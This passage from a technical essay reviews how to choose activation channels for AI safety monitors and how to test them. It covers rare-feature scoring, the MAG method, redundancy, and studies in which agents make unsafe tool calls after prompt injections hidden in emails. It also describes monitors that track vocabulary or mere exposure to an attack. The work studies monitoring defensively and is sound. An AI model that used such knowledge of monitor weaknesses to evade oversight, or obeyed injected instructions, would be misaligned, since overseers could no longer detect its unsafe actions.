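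The probe's direction had a cosine of 0.002 with the direction of greatest variance. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the direction of greatest variance was no help in finding the useful one. Carmichael used the four statistics to rate tokens, not to choose channels, so this is indirect evidence about selection.

### Giving rare channels a chance

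One response is to weight channels by rarity, for example by −log₂ p, where p is how often the channel is on. The perfect detector then scores 13.3 and the fair coin scores 1. Mapping entropy similarly favours rare channels, but Holtzman and colleagues showed this in a simulation that contained no fault to detect. In a real model, a feature for an obscure place name can be as rare as one for sabotage.

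Selecting only rare features also doesn't reduce the number of candidates much. The average feature in OpenAI's GPT‑4o autoencoder fires on one token in 8,000, so at least 90% of its 512,000 features must fire on at most one token in 800.

A builder who can monitor ten channels could also fill seven places by the usual score and reserve three for rare channels. For a score with diminishing returns, the proof of the 63% guarantee shows that ten greedy steps reach at least 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the best score for ten channels, while seven steps reach at least 52%. That loss is acceptable, but the builder still needs a rule for filling the three reserved places, because three random picks from 512,000 features would almost certainly miss the right one. OpenAI's random checks on traffic that its probes did not flag follow a similar idea, but nobody has published a test of reserved channels in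 a monitor.

The most promising remedy is to record the model on inputs where the fault is more common. If the fault occurs on 10% of them, the perfect detector's entropy rises from 0.0015 to 0.47 bits, and the builder can find it with ordinary scores. The builder needs a rough idea of the fault to collect these inputs, but doesn't have to label any of them.

Some behaviour is hard to provoke in this way. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that many reasoning behaviours, such as self-reflection, emerge spontaneously and are hard to control with prompts. Researchers usually find them by searching the model's written reasoning for keywords.

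Selecting channels with targeted text can also pick out ones that respond to the text's wording. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that fires on text from formal problem-solving. The feature responds to words such as "cube", "category" and "accurately", and it fires just as strongly on descriptions of artwork or data layouts, so a reasoning monitor that relied on it would be detecting vocabulary.

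### Asking the model instead of labelling examples

Mining via Activation Geometry (MAG), a method from July 2026, uses an instruction in plain language to specify what is relevant. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, put the same question in front of every input and measure how the activations change:

1. Run the model on an input p and record m(p), the residual stream at the last token of the final layer.
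2. Put an instruction Q in front of the input, such as a request to decide whether the prompt is malicious, and record m(Q‖p).
3. Take the difference, m(Q‖p) − m(p).
4. Check whether the model gives "yes" or "no" the higher probability as its answer, and sort the inputs into two groups accordingly.
5. Average each group and subtract one average from the other.

The last step takes a difference in means, as Goodfire did for reward hacking, but uses the model's own answers instead of labels. The result is a direction in activation space. The researchers also tried variations, such as subtracting the activation for the instruction alone.

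The main tests of MAG used Llama‑3.1‑8B and Gemma‑2‑9B. In one test, the question was whether each of 80 objects belongs in a desert, and a classifier had to predict the model's answers for objects the classifier hadn't seen. On Gemma, the classifier's AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.86 with ordinary activations to 0.96 with MAG. The gain was much smaller, from 0.62 to 0.66, in a test of whether prompts were malicious, which used about 1,800 prompts from 18 security and general datasets. These figures use whichever variation did best in each test, so they somewhat overstate MAG's performance.

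Pushing Gemma's activations along the desert direction changed its answer from "no" to "yes" for 11 of 12 neutral objects, while the direction for malicious prompts changed none. MAG thus worked best on simple concepts and worst on malicious prompts, the one concept a security monitor would need to detect.

The model's answers can also be wrong. Llama's answer differed from the dataset's label on 951 of the roughly 1,800 prompts, and Gemma's on 979, so using these answers in place of labels would be slightly less accurate than tossing a coin. Qwen‑2.5‑32B classified only 15 prompts as malicious. LeVi and colleagues acknowledge that MAG tracks the model's judgement and that they haven't shown this judgement to be correct.

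Their best-known figure, 94.7%, comes from another use of the method, predicting which of six datasets would most improve a prompt-injection classifier when added to its training data. A combination of three MAG scores picked the best dataset in 18 of the 19 trials where it could be computed, compared with one in six for guessing. Over all 50 trials, the best pair of scores was right 62% of the time.

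The researchers also chose the winning combination on the same trials used to score it. Eight variations of MAG and eight similarity measures make 64 pairs, which allow 41,664 combinations of three. If each combination were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, about 35 would get at least 18 of the 19 trials right by chance. Real combinations overlap heavily, so this is only a rough guide to the risk.

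MAG produces a direction that mixes all the coordinates, so it doesn't by itself choose a small set. A builder could rank channels by how much their averages differ between the "yes" and "no" groups, then apply a redundancy penalty, but LeVi and colleagues didn't try this. The useful channels might also differ in ordinary traffic, where the question is absent. Ordinary activations predicted the answers about objects with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97, so much of the signal is present without the question, though perhaps in different channels.

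### When a second copy earns its place

So far redundancy has looked like waste, but two copies of a useful channel can be better than one. Let each channel read the same signal s with its own noise:

X₁ = s + n₁, X₂ = s + n₂

If the two channels have independent noise, each with variance σ², their average has noise variance σ²/2. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and a fault raises s by 2σ. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, one channel detects 37% of faults and the average of the two detects 69%.

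In a trained network, "noise" means everything else that a channel responds to, and near-copies may well share it. If their noise has a correlation of 0.9, averaging two of them reduces the noise variance by only 5%, and the average catches 39% of faults, only slightly more than one channel catches alone.

A second copy also protects against drift. If further training has a 10% chance of ruining each channel, and the two fail independently, there is only a 1% chance that both fail. Copies that depend on the same earlier neurons probably won't fail independently. A spare doesn't have to use any of the budget until the first channel fails, but reading both from the start gives a warning if they increasingly disagree.

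In *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that learning systems do best with an intermediate level of redundancy, because too little loses structure and too much collapses everything onto the same few patterns. They measure redundancy by how far the joint distribution of a set of variables is from independence. Total correlation is one version of this measure.

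Bi and colleagues illustrate their theory with experiments only on masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. The optimum they describe applies to what a network learns, not to how many copies a builder should monitor. They also cite a finding by Vedant Nanda and colleagues that randomly dropping neurons from the middle layers of pretrained networks hardly reduced accuracy on later tasks. When information is spread that widely, random sets are hard for any selection rule to beat.

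A redundancy penalty harms a monitor when the copies measure something that matters with separate errors and the channel that replaces the second copy carries no information about the fault. In the example above, replacing X₂ with pure noise would lower detection from 69% to 37%. The penalty helps when the copies make the same errors, or when the replacement detects a different fault. A builder can't tell which case applies from unlabelled statistics, because they don't show whether the replacement is useful. The builder can hedge by lowering the penalty or allowing two copies of each signal, and then compare the versions on labelled events.

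### Testing a frozen set

A sound test keeps the labels away from the selection:

1. Choose the channels from unlabelled recordings, with settings such as the bin width and the strength of the penalty fixed in advance.
2. Freeze the list.
3. Train the same simple detector on the frozen set and on each rival set, using labelled events from one group of conversations.
4. Score all the detectors on labelled events from other conversations.
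5. Repeat at several budgets, such as 5, 10, 30 and 100 channels, on several copies of the model trained from different random seeds, and on inputs unlike those in the recordings.

If the builder adjusts the penalty after seeing the scores, the selection has used labels, and the final score must come from new events. Step 3 also uses labels, so it tests the channels rather than a complete label-free monitor. A builder who will have no labels in practice should add a version of the test that sets each threshold from unlabelled traffic, for example at the level a channel exceeds on one input in 1,000.

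The comparison should include random sets, to test whether the selection rule does better than chance. A rule no better than random selection would beat all of 99 random sets only 1% of the time. The comparison should also include the channels with the highest variance, to test whether the more elaborate score justifies its extra computation. A set chosen with labels indicates roughly what the same budget could achieve, and a detector that uses all the channels shows how much performance is lost by limiting their number.

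Carmichael gives an example of why the random comparison matters. The probe and a confidence-based monitor each flagged 20% of GPT‑2's tokens, and the errors that the probe caught and the monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Replacing the probe with random flagging would have given only slightly less, 13.0%.

AUROC can hide a poor monitor when faults are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs with 100 faults, it catches 90 faults and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The test should also report the share of faults the monitor catches at a false-alarm rate that staff can handle. It should include enough faults to estimate that share well, because a monitor that catches 30 out of 30 could still miss nearly 10% of faults in general, at the 95% confidence level.

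### Exposure is easier to detect than commitment

Even a careful test can mislead if its labels don't separate reading a malicious instruction from acting on it. An AI agent may read such an instruction hidden in an email and ignore it. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, distinguishes exposure, where the instruction is present in what the agent reads, from commitment, where the agent makes the unsafe tool call.

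The main experiment used 280 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks. Qwen2.5‑7B encountered no attack in 40 cases, resisted an attack in 99 and made an unsafe tool call in 141. Sinha trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the rest and applied it to the steps before the call. The probe flagged all 141 in advance, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model resisted.

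Training only on attacked cases, unsafe against safe, forces a probe to learn the difference that matters. These are the AUROCs for the two kinds of training:

| Model | Trained on all cases: exposure | Trained on all cases: commitment | Trained on attacked cases: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5‑7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral‑7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo‑2‑7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

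On Mistral, the first probe ranked attacked cases below clean ones, so probes trained with the same labels learned different things on different models. The last column combines better training examples with a stronger type of probe. With the original type, Qwen's commitment score rises only from 0.672 to 0.763, so the better examples account for about half of the improvement.

This is a problem for label-free scores because an agent can't comply with an attack it hasn't seen, so exposure is always at least as common as commitment. If attacks reach 1% of inputs and the agent complies with a tenth of them, a channel that perfectly tracks exposure has 0.081 bits of entropy, while one that perfectly tracks commitment has 0.011. Asking the model may not help either. Qwen's answers about whether an attack was present were almost perfect, but its forecasts of its own compliance had an AUROC of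 just 0.615.

Changing the inputs also changed which probe was best. The previously stronger probe fell to 0.572 on other wordings of the attack and 0.684 on travel tasks. The original type of probe, which compares an activation with the average of each group, scored 0.756 and 0.837 respectively. These tests contained only 33 and 15 unsafe actions, so the figures are uncertain. All three models were tested on the same benchmark, and no attacker tried to evade the probes.

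### How much the original activations add

A classifier that read only the visible text predicted Qwen's commitment as well as the activation probe did, with an AUROC of 0.855. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both training and testing, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. So a chosen set of channels may score well only because it carries information also available in the transcript.

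Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested a related possibility in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked models whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and added a hint towards one answer. A monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer, which the researchers knew from a second run without the hint. The monitor was a few extra trained weights that switched on after the answer and could use everything the model had computed.

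The researchers trained one monitor on the original run and three others on reruns of nearly the same conversation. One rerun paraphrased the text, one packed the whole exchange into a single user message, and one added a system prompt. Each monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives average AUROCs over five seeds, along with a baseline that uses only how strongly the model favoured its answer:

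| Source of the monitor's information | Qwen3‑14B | Qwen3‑32B | Gemma‑4‑12B | Gemma‑4‑31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased rerun | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single-message rerun | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Rerun with system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations always did best here, but their lead over the strongest rerun was never more than 0.014. For Gemma‑4‑12B, the confidence intervals for their lead over two of the reruns included zero. In a second task, where a planted note told the model to approve some code, their lead over the strongest rerun was about 0.01 on both models tested.

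The advantage was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint had an effect. All the methods did worse on those cases, and the strength of the answer was a much poorer guide, with AUROCs up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. A test of selected channels should therefore include a monitor that reads only the transcript or a rerun. It should also report the difficult cases separately, because an average over easy cases could make two very different sets look equally good.

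Oldfield and colleagues used questions with two possible one-word answers and turned off written reasoning. Their monitors could also read the whole model, so the results don't show how much of the small advantage would remain with ten channels.

### A signal that some models lose

The test needs several models because a signal may be readable in one and almost absent in another. Carmichael measured the hidden-error signal in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same kind of data with much the same method. Three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (parallel units that pass information between tokens) had correlations of 0.100 to 0.106. Six models with other designs had correlations of 0.21 to 0.38. Trying every layer didn't help the first three models, and more flexible probes, tried on two of them, helped little.

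Probes trained on shuffled labels test whether such numbers are an artefact. On GPT‑2, these probes averaged 0.014, against 0.292 for the real probe. Controlling for confidence mattered even more. Across 14 models, it removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation, so most of what an ordinary probe found was already visible in the model's output.

The title's claim that architecture determines what a monitor can read is stronger than the evidence. Carmichael used seven random seeds for each probe but only one training run of each model, so chance variation in training could explain part of the difference. The numbers of layers and heads also changed together. The training method clearly matters too, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093.

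The signal can also fade within one training run. After about half a billion tokens, the correlation was 0.315 for Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model and 0.297 for its 1.4-billion-parameter model. By the end of training, the smaller model's correlation had fallen to 0.246 and the larger model's to 0.106, even though the larger model had become better at predicting text than the smaller one.
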